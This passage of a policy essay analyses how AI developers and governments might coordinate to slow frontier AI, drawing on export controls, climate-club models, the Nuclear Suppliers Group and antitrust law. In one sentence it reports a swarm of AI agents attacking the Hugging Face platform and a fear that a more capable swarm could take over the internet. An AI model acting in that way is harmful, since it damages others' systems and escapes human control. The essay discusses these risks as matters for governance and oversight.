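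The value of a supplier's refusal depends on whether anyone else sells a substitute. Suppose a chip factory needs three kinds of machine, and a different company is the only maker of each. Any one of the three companies can stop the factory by refusing to sell. If all three companies make all three kinds, they must all refuse, because the factory can buy everything it needs from any one of them. A government that wants to keep advanced chips from a rival therefore needs only one ally's help if that ally is the only source of a necessary machine, but if several suppliers make the machine, it needs all of them to refuse.

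In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, mostly on its own at first. It could withhold its own companies' machines, as well as the American parts and software that foreign machines use. But it needed the Netherlands to hold back ASML's machines, and Japan to hold back those of Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron.

Both joined in 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July, and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in September. ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China. Belfield attributes the allies' cooperation to their own worries about China's capabilities and to the politics of their alliance with the United States. They joined fairly quickly, and having to persuade only two other governments surely helped.

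However, the three countries did not adopt the same rules. Senator Ricketts, a Republican who wants tighter controls, complains that allied companies sell China what stricter American rules stop American companies from selling (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for the same policy, reports that China has imported hundreds of advanced DUV machines from the Netherlands. The United States had also weakened its bargaining position by acting first. Its companies had already given up sales, and its allies could let their own companies make those sales instead.

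A bill now before Congress would take away the allies' power to refuse. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, would give allied suppliers 150 days to match American controls, with one possible 90-day extension. If an ally did not, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's equipment on the legal basis that it contains American technology, and any amount could be enough. The bill would also restrict servicing of machines that China already has. The bill describes a diplomatic agreement, including positive incentives, as the best way to bring allies into line, but allies would negotiate knowing that refusal would probably bring the same restrictions.

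The Dutch government has fought the bill. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and was prepared to consider countermeasures if it passed, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

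The Netherlands has a lot to lose. China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. But the Dutch also want to stay close to the United States. Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, in June, the same week that his government was lobbying against the bill in Washington.

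In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, judged that it had looked unlikely to pass until a chip-smuggling scandal broke in November, but was now likely to become part of the annual defence bill. He also expected the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply it. So the Dutch may lose their formal power to refuse but keep some influence.

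### Whether suppliers could enforce an AI agreement

So far, the suppliers have mostly used their leverage to hold China back. Belfield proposes using it to enforce common rules instead. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large numbers of advanced AI chips only if inspectors found that it followed agreed safety standards. The supplier countries would not need to persuade the whole world, because nobody can easily buy such chips elsewhere. Belfield expects countries to join partly to keep their access to the chips.

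This works only if buyers need a continuing supply. Belfield argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because a new generation soon makes the old one uncompetitive. Chipmaking machines last longer, but the Vandenberg Coalition points out that DUV machines need constant servicing from ASML. A supplier that controls servicing can pressure a customer years after the sale, and ease that pressure if the customer complies.

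Cutting off a company's chip supply takes time to have an effect, though. Suppose a company plans to double its stock of chips at a steady rate over a year, and suppliers cut it off on the first day. After six months it has a third fewer chips than it planned, and after a year it has half as many. But it keeps the chips it already has and can use them all to finish a forbidden training run. It might also rent chips in another country, a loophole that the United States moved to close in November. Control over supplies might therefore do little to stop a developer that expected to win the race within months.

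The threat also fails if a country expects suppliers to cut it off whatever it does, because it then has no reason to comply. Belfield acknowledges that current controls already deny China advanced chips, but argues that his proposal would at least give it a way to regain access. Suppliers would have to keep that promise, and China might doubt that American politicians would let them.

Using the leverage can also weaken it. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but sales limits do give those companies a reason to speed up. Belfield thought in 2024 that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. An agreement that depends on China's need for foreign equipment may last only as long as that need does.

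An agreement would also be much easier to enforce against China than against the United States. The Netherlands could in principle refuse to service the machines that make chips for American AI companies, but this would hurt ASML's other customers and invite American retaliation. The Dutch government is unlikely to try it while it is struggling to keep control of its own export policy. China also has leverage through rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. Reiners recalls that when China restricted their export in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too. If each side can cut off something the other needs, both have a reason to keep an agreement, but either can also threaten a cutoff before signing to get better terms.

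## Decide who belongs inside and what to do about outsiders

An outsider can ruin an agreement even without the power to block it. It may race ahead while the members hold back, or sell what they have agreed to withhold. The members can try to bring outsiders in, but each new member makes the group harder to run. They can also put those that stay out at a disadvantage, which works better on some outsiders than on others.

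### The case for starting with few members

A minilateral club is an agreement among the few actors that matter most to a problem, often with benefits reserved for members. In *Minilateralism* (2009), Naím urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and instead bring together the smallest number that could have the largest effect on a problem. He called this the "magic number" and put it at about 20 for climate change, since the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of the world's greenhouse gases, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation.

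In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, Victor (2006) argued for narrowing the main climate agreements to the most important countries and using more non-binding promises. Governments that are unsure what they can deliver tend to promise little if the promise binds them, but may set ambitious goals if it doesn't. In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), he calculated that 12 emitters, counting the European Union as one, accounted for 77% of emissions. He thought universal treaties were a bad way to start, because they let governments hide behind whatever the least willing would accept.

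*Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) found that even agreements with many members often rest on a small core. The usual example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. *Minilateralism* (Tirkey, 2021) traces it to talks between the major trading powers, which then extended the results to other countries. The GATT had 23 founding members, and by 2015 its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 161.

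Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, warns that trade makes cooperation in small groups look easier than it is in other areas. GATT members could deny lower tariffs to outsiders, so countries had a selfish reason to join, whereas climate talks are mostly about sharing out costs. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, a small group of leaders produced an accord after two weeks of talks among all the countries had failed, but only by avoiding the question of who should cut emissions by how much. Reducing the number of negotiators had not changed what their governments wanted. An AI agreement to share incident reports would be more like the GATT, because members could keep the reports to themselves, while an agreement to pace AI development would be more like one to cut emissions.

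Choosing members by their present importance can also go wrong. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits only for industrialised countries, but most of the growth in emissions came from other countries, as Victor (2016) points out in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*. He had also warned that large emitters would hesitate to adopt costly rules if business could move to countries without them. An AI agreement limited to today's leading developers would have both problems if a newcomer could overtake them.

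### Why stable clubs tend to be small

A club is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that stable clubs tend to be small when cooperation would be most valuable.

Suppose that ten identical developers each decide how much safety work to do. Each unit of work gives every developer a benefit of 1. Doing one unit costs a developer 0.5, two cost 2, three cost 4.5 and ten cost 50. A developer that considers only its own benefit does one unit. Members of a club also count the benefit to one another, so each does as many units as the club has members. In a club of three, for example, each member does three units, while each outsider still does one.

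| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A club of three is stable because its members would gain nothing by leaving, and an outsider's payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14 if it joined. A club of four is unstable because a member could gain 1.5 by leaving. If all ten joined, each would get more than five times what it gets with no club, but any one of them could do better still by leaving while the other nine stayed. The club of three achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

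This result is harsher than in the earlier example of six developers, where four could keep an agreement because the other three would give up if one left. In that example, each developer either held back or didn't. Here, the remaining members cut back only a little when one leaves, because they still gain by working together, and that response is too mild to deter anyone from leaving.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, uses a similar model and also gets two or three members, however many countries there are. This favours small numbers, because three developers out of five could make much of the total effort, while three out of a hundred would hardly matter. The model also fits Olson's point that a small group does more without any agreement. Ten equal countries acting separately make 10% of the effort that would be best for all of them, while two would make 50%.

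### What happens when a club penalises outsiders

Nordhaus proposed to enlarge a climate club by making it expensive to stay out. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join. For the United States, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and the other rich countries already in the club, the annual figures were as follows.

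| Billions of dollars a year | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total with no tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on trade | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

Without the tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With it, joining would bring a gain of $44.1 billion.

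Nordhaus tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for a climate club. No region joined when the tariff was zero. With a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and with a price of $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. With a price of $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring every region in. At medium tariffs, a target price of $100 led to a lower average global carbon price than a target of $50, because so many regions chose to pay the tariff that few were left to charge it.

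Most sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, but a small tariff can benefit a large importer by lowering the price of what it buys. Members are therefore willing to carry out the threat. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines is a more ordinary sanction, because ASML loses the sales. Governments in an AI club could come closer to Nordhaus's design by restricting the products of developers that refused common safety tests. The members' own companies would gain customers, but governments would also be tempted to write the tests to suit those companies.

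The model assumes that nobody retaliates, which is doubtful. Falkner notes that the United States, China and India all challenged a European plan to make foreign airlines join the EU's emissions trading scheme. Nobody challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, largely because every major economy had accepted the treaty. A penalty might therefore bring in an AI developer from a medium-sized country that needs access to the members' markets. It is much less likely to sway the United States or China, which have huge markets of their own and can retaliate.

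Members could offer outsiders money instead, but Nordhaus left payments out of his club because they can make it unstable. Suppose three members share a gain of 300, and any two can decide how to split it. If each gets 100, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two 120, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely because, whatever the split, some pair can do better. A single rule for everyone, such as a common safety test, gives members less to renegotiate than a list of individually negotiated computing quotas.

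### Why a leading state might want fewer partners

A leading state often has to choose between asking a lot of a few partners and asking a little of many. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models this choice. The leader decides how much effort to demand, knowing that some states will stay out if it demands too much. A large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller one forms a broader coalition whose members contribute less.

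An example much simpler than their model suggests why. Suppose a leader could get three partners if it asked each for 10 units of effort, or ten partners if it asked each for 4, and that it must contribute at the same rate in proportion to its size. If it is five times as large as each partner, the narrow club produces 50 + 30 = 80 units and the broad one 20 + 40 = 60. If it is the same size as each partner, the narrow club produces 10 + 30 = 40 units and the broad one 4 + 40 = 44. A large leader does much of the work itself, so a demanding standard matters more to it than having many members.

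The United States is a large leader because it has most of the world's AI computing power. The model suggests that such a leader would prefer a few committed partners, and that China, with much less to contribute, would prefer many loosely committed ones. American controls on chipmaking equipment, which depend on Japan and the Netherlands, fit this fairly well.

### How seven nuclear suppliers became 48

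In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. This group of seven suppliers became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

It was a successful example of minilateralism in the middle of the Cold War. The two superpowers were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, so they could cooperate against the spread of the technology without either falling behind. Although the group was small, it included France, an important supplier that had refused to sign the much larger Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

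The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978 and has 48 today. It needed to grow because more countries had learned to make nuclear equipment, and a supplier outside the group could sell what the members withheld. But the group decides by consensus, so every new member received a veto. China joined in 2004 and has opposed India's membership since India applied in 2016, on the grounds that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

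Many developing countries have complained that the group is a suppliers' cartel. They had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and then a group they didn't belong to decided what they could buy. The group made this complaint harder to answer in 2008, when it exempted India, at American urging, from the rule that customers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. This gave India, which had never signed the treaty, access to nuclear trade on easier terms than countries that had signed it.

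Some outsiders got nuclear technology from other sources. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The group probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to say by how much, because inspections and American promises to defend allies also helped.

The suppliers had an advantage that AI companies lack, because they could sell enriched uranium without teaching the buyer how to build a centrifuge. A company that buys a model's answers can use them to train a similar model.

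### Whether the AI group will stay small

Building the best model has become more expensive, while matching an existing one has become cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models was growing about 2.4-fold a year. It also estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving roughly every eight months. If both trends continue and a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today, a new frontier model would cost about $5.8 billion in two years. A model as good as today's would then cost about $125 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

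Over time, fewer companies may therefore be able to build the best model while more are able to build a dangerous one. Both figures cover only training and may not hold for newer methods, but they are consistent with companies quickly passing fixed levels of capability while only three make the strongest public models.

Anyone who can download an open-weight model doesn't have to pay to train one. In 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, China is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. That could slow the spread of new models, but not of those already published.

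Followers can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

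How long the members of an agreement can pause depends heavily on whether outsiders can do their own research or only copy. Suppose the members stop improving their models for a year, and an outsider is four months behind. If the outsider does its own research at its old pace, it catches up after four months and is eight months ahead by the end of the year. If it can only copy, it catches up and then has nothing better to copy. The members could leave out a developer that only copies, but they would need to include every developer that can advance on its own, or keep their pauses shorter than that developer's lag.

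The leading Chinese developers are probably somewhere in between. Some of their progress may come from copying, but they also do original research, so they might well keep advancing if American companies paused. A pause of more than a few months would probably have to include them.

Imitators threaten an agreement to keep dangerous capabilities from others as much as independent rivals do. Members can look for customers who collect suspiciously large numbers of answers from their models, and refuse to publish the weights of their strongest models. Because followers are so close behind, these measures will probably gain members months rather than years. A few months could still be valuable if, for example, software companies used the time to fix flaws that a new model had learned to exploit.

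### The clubs on offer in 2026

By November 2026, governments and companies could choose among three AI clubs. The American-led Pax Silica began in December 2025, and China plans to base the second, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted the third, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

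| Club | Who has signed | Main purpose | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the United States, Japan, Germany and the EU | Secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, including China | Cooperate on AI development and access | United States |
| Paris Call | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Test models and share alerts about serious incidents | United States, China, Google and Meta |

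None of the three includes both leading states. The Paris Call is the only one mainly about safety, and it includes two of the three companies with the strongest models. But its members promise outside testing only "where appropriate", and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call may be enough for sharing incident reports, but it is far from enough for pacing, because Google and every leading Chinese developer could carry on as before.

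Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation are competing for members. The Jerusalem Post describes a draft American letter telling 35 governments that they cannot belong to both. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both. Making countries choose is nearly the opposite of what Naím recommended, since he wanted clubs to admit any country willing to follow the rules. Nordhaus's penalties work best when there is a single club, and if two clubs each punish countries for joining the other, the likely result is two blocs.

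Two blocs need not be a disaster. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that if talks among the twenty or so largest emitters broke down into two or three competing treaties, emissions would still fall. But one group's emission cuts help the other, whereas each AI bloc hopes to get ahead of the other. Both AI blocs would be safer if each required its own developers to pass good safety tests, but they would be worse off than with no blocs at all if each mainly helped its developers move faster.

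The membership lists give mixed support to the model by Stone and his co-authors. The model suggests that a smaller leader would prefer a broad club, and China has chosen one. It also suggests that a state as dominant as the United States would prefer a narrow and demanding club, but Pax Silica is broad and its declaration is not binding. This may be because Pax Silica is partly about access to minerals, for which the United States needs many partners.

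### The objection that those at risk have no say

An AI catastrophe could harm people in every country, but few countries have a frontier AI company. In July 2026, the United Nations held the first session of a forum on AI governance in which all 193 member states had a seat. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

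Falkner says an agreement can be legitimate either because everyone affected had a fair part in making it or because it solves the problem. Supporters of small clubs mostly rely on the second reason. Naím expected excluded countries to call his approach undemocratic, and answered that a good deal among a few countries could later be opened to the rest. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) complained that he and his critics had almost entirely ignored questions of law and norms.

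Leaving actors out can also make the results worse. In Nordhaus's model, the members of a club count only the harm they do to one another, so their effort is proportional to their share of the world economy. The United States and China produce roughly two-fifths of world output, so by this reasoning even a perfect agreement between them would lead each to make only about 40% of the effort that would be best for the world. A club of companies would probably do less, because companies count only their own losses.

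This does not mean that everyone should have a veto. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN meeting, governments' top priority was building their own capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. Talks among 193 governments might therefore produce a useful agreement on access to AI but very little on frontier risks. The United States also sent only working-level officials to the meeting, and the forum has a mandate for only one more session so far.

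For climate change, the political theorist Robyn Eckersley proposed a council of eight to 23 countries, chosen from those most capable of acting, most responsible for the problem and most vulnerable to it. The council would negotiate first and then seek the approval of all other countries. Falkner doubts this would break the deadlock, because the vulnerable countries would bring the old disagreements into the council. He also thinks no such council could legitimately force its decisions on everyone else.

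An AI club could involve outsiders without giving them a veto. Its members could publish the results of safety tests, warn every government about dangerous incidents, and let countries without a frontier company choose some of the inspectors. These steps would place little burden on the members and might make outsiders more willing to help, for instance by refusing to host the data centres of a developer that had broken the rules. Outsiders whom the members ignored would have less reason to cooperate, and they could bypass the club more easily than the nuclear suppliers' customers could, because they could download an open model.

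## Apply the tests to the AI companies' plan to slow down together

In September 2026, the heads of four leading American AI companies agreed in public, within a day, that AI development should slow down. Theories that favour small groups predict quick agreement like this. Nearly three months later, none of the four had promised to develop AI at any particular speed.

### From a conditional offer to a White House accord

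In June, Anthropic published an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. In the essay's central offer, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It saw little point in stopping alone, because that would mostly change who was in front.

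In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge matters when each company will slow down only if the others do, because each needs to know that the others are willing.

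On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

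Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He didn't want to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

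Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued.

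The Trump administration did not grant the waiver. Instead, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls. Stan (*‘This is a start’*, 2026) attributes the accord largely to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In October a White House task force began work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the task force and the six companies that had signed agreed on some.

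### What each company has promised

The deadlines in the table come from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Who | Commitment | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access | Committed in September 2026, starting immediately |
| OpenAI | Do the same | No date |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
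| The same six | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| The same six | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| The same six | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| The same six | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

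Nothing in the table limits how fast a company may develop AI. Anthropic's June statement comes closest, but it describes what the company expects it would do if others did the same. Musk and Hassabis's endorsement of Amodei's essay is weaker still. The tests therefore apply separately to the existing accord on controls and auditors and to a hypothetical slowdown.

### How many companies would gain by slowing down

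The first test is to find the smallest group that gains by acting without the rest. For outside evaluators, that group seems to be a single company, since Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for anyone. Anthropic may also gain privately. Amodei says in his second essay that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

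A slowdown is different. Anthropic says it will pause only if others do, which implies that it can't gain by pausing alone.

The earlier example with rivalry gives a rough idea of how many companies it would take. A developer that slows down gives up 10, gains 3 for every developer that slows down, including itself, and loses 2 for every American developer that keeps racing. Suppose five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta) face four Chinese ones. The table shows what each American developer that slows down gets, depending on how much it loses to each Chinese developer.

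| American developers that slow down | Chinese developers take nothing | Each takes 1 | Each takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 | −9 | −13 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

The three companies that had been working together for several weeks would all lose if they slowed down without the other developers. Adding SpaceXAI makes up the four companies named in the lawsuit, which would break even at best. If Meta joins too, the five gain if Chinese competition is weak enough. If it isn't, they need a sixth member from China, and then each gets a payoff of 2 even if the other three Chinese developers race at full speed.

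The accord also has six signatories, but one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips. Its signature doesn't take a competitor out of the race, though it may help in other ways.

These payoffs are invented, and a company that feared a catastrophe more would need fewer partners. Still, the first test shows fairly clearly that one company can gain by opening itself to evaluators alone, while a real slowdown probably takes all five American developers and perhaps a Chinese one.

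### What a slowdown does to rivalry

The second test is how far one company's gain is another's loss. A company that hires an auditor gives its rivals almost nothing to exploit, but one that delays a model may lose customers to them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes this worse because investors will pay more for a company that seems likely to win. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow and is telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. OpenAI has at least put off its share sale beyond this year while it continues its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

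Recursive self-improvement also raises the value of being ahead, which would give each company a stronger reason to race. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a company with a two-month lead has AI that can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as its rival's can. If AI did so much of the research that the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long.

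A speed limit would therefore reduce rivalry if the companies could agree on one. The best time to do so is before the doubling time falls, while the leader has less to give up. If Amodei is right that progress has already sped up since the summer, the companies may have little time left. On the second test, the auditor accord does well, but a slowdown does badly now and would do worse if companies waited.

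### What evaluators and auditors could detect

The third test is whether the parties can detect a breach and respond to it. Embedded evaluators look promising for detection. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Amodei wants them to examine training processes as well as finished models. They might therefore notice a company using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which is probably the hardest breach for outsiders to detect.

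Suppose a company starts a secret project, and embedded evaluators have a one-in-three chance of noticing it each month. They would have a 91% chance of noticing it within six months. Outsiders with a one-in-twenty chance each month would have only a 26% chance of noticing it within six months. The evaluators' chances would depend on whether staff talked to them freely and whether the company could keep them out of some meetings.

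The accord's external auditors have a narrower job. They assess whether a company's internal controls work, and a committee of the company's board reads their reports. Under the published commitments, each company must also have its own minimum standards for those controls. An auditor might catch a company breaking its own rules, such as by skipping a promised test, but couldn't report it for developing AI too fast, because no rule forbids that.

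Responding to a breach is harder. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. No AI evaluator has that kind of backing.

He is right about the law, but companies have another way to respond. If evaluators reported that one company had broken an agreement, or if a company suddenly expelled its evaluators, the others could go back to racing. This threat can be enough to deter cheating if they would respond before the cheater had won. Government penalties would be better, though, because carrying out the threat puts everyone in more danger.

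So evaluators could make a slowdown fairly easy to check, at least in companies that let them in. Auditors like those in the accord could not do this, and the parties have no good way to punish a breach.

### Who can block the plan

If a slowdown requires all five American developers, any one of them can block it, and so can demand something for taking part. Meta is the most interesting case. Zuckerberg was not among the three executives who, according to the lawsuit, agreed with Amodei on 12 September, but a little over two weeks later he was the main author of the text that everyone signed. That text included controls and auditors but did not limit speed.

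Nothing published shows that Meta threatened to stay out. Zuckerberg called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, and an agreement that suits everyone is bound to have easy terms. But bargaining theory also predicts easy terms when the others can't gain without the least willing member. Meta is divided on the question, since its chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk both signed the July statement.

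Microsoft and Amazon could not block the accord. Their leaders, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch, but the others went ahead without their signatures. The two companies would matter more to a slowdown that relied on counting chips, since both own huge numbers of them.

The most important pivotal actor is the American government, although it develops no frontier models. Only Congress can impose a speed limit on every American company, and the government would also have to impose any penalties. The government can also give the companies a reason to sign a weaker agreement. The accord does well on the fourth test because it would still be worth having if it lost a signatory, while a slowdown does poorly because any one of five companies or the government could stop it.

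### How much time American companies could gain alone

The fifth test is who must join for an agreement to work. An auditor at Google is useful whether or not Alibaba has one, so the accord can work without Chinese members. A slowdown can work without them only for a while, and it gains the same amount of time as a full stop would.

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies continued at their usual speed, the Chinese companies would catch up in seven months, which the American companies could spend on safety work. If the American companies went at half speed, the Chinese companies would catch up in 14 months. The American companies would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would again gain seven months for safety work. At three-quarters speed,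 the Chinese companies would catch up in 28 months, and the gain would still be seven months.

This is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, but it assumes that Chinese companies don't depend on American progress at all. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose that a share c of Chinese progress depends on American progress, so that when American companies lose half their speed, Chinese companies lose c/2 of theirs. The Americans then gain 7/(1 − c) months before the Chinese catch up.

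| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Time gained before Chinese companies catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| A quarter | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months |

c would have to be about 42% to gain a full year and about 71% to gain two. Nobody knows the true value of c. Better security at American companies would lengthen the lag, but once Chinese companies had learned to do without American models, an American slowdown would no longer hold them back.

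Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest starting with domestic rules and trying to extend them to other countries later. That seems reasonable for a slowdown of several months. For one of a year or more, the American companies would need Chinese partners or some luck.

### Why antitrust law counts against a small group

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that they don't consider justifications. As Felstead explains, a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because rivals promise one another not to develop or release products.

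He considers a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others hear about it and stop work on similar models. They resume when they have dealt with the danger.

If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the scheme is fairly safe legally because there is no agreement, but it may not achieve much. If developers sign a contract to stop together, the scheme is much more likely both to work and to be illegal. Felstead also considers a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.

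Every measure recommended under the third test can therefore be used against the companies in court. A commitment is evidence that the companies agreed. The duty to notify rivals and the inspections show what they agreed to. Penalties show that each company expected to be held to its word.

The suit, Buist v. Anthropic, shows that plaintiffs may think they need little evidence. Stan reports that it relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and OpenAI's statement about several weeks of joint work as confirmation. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less, but they don't say the safety concerns are fake. They want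 triple damages and an order for the companies to stop.

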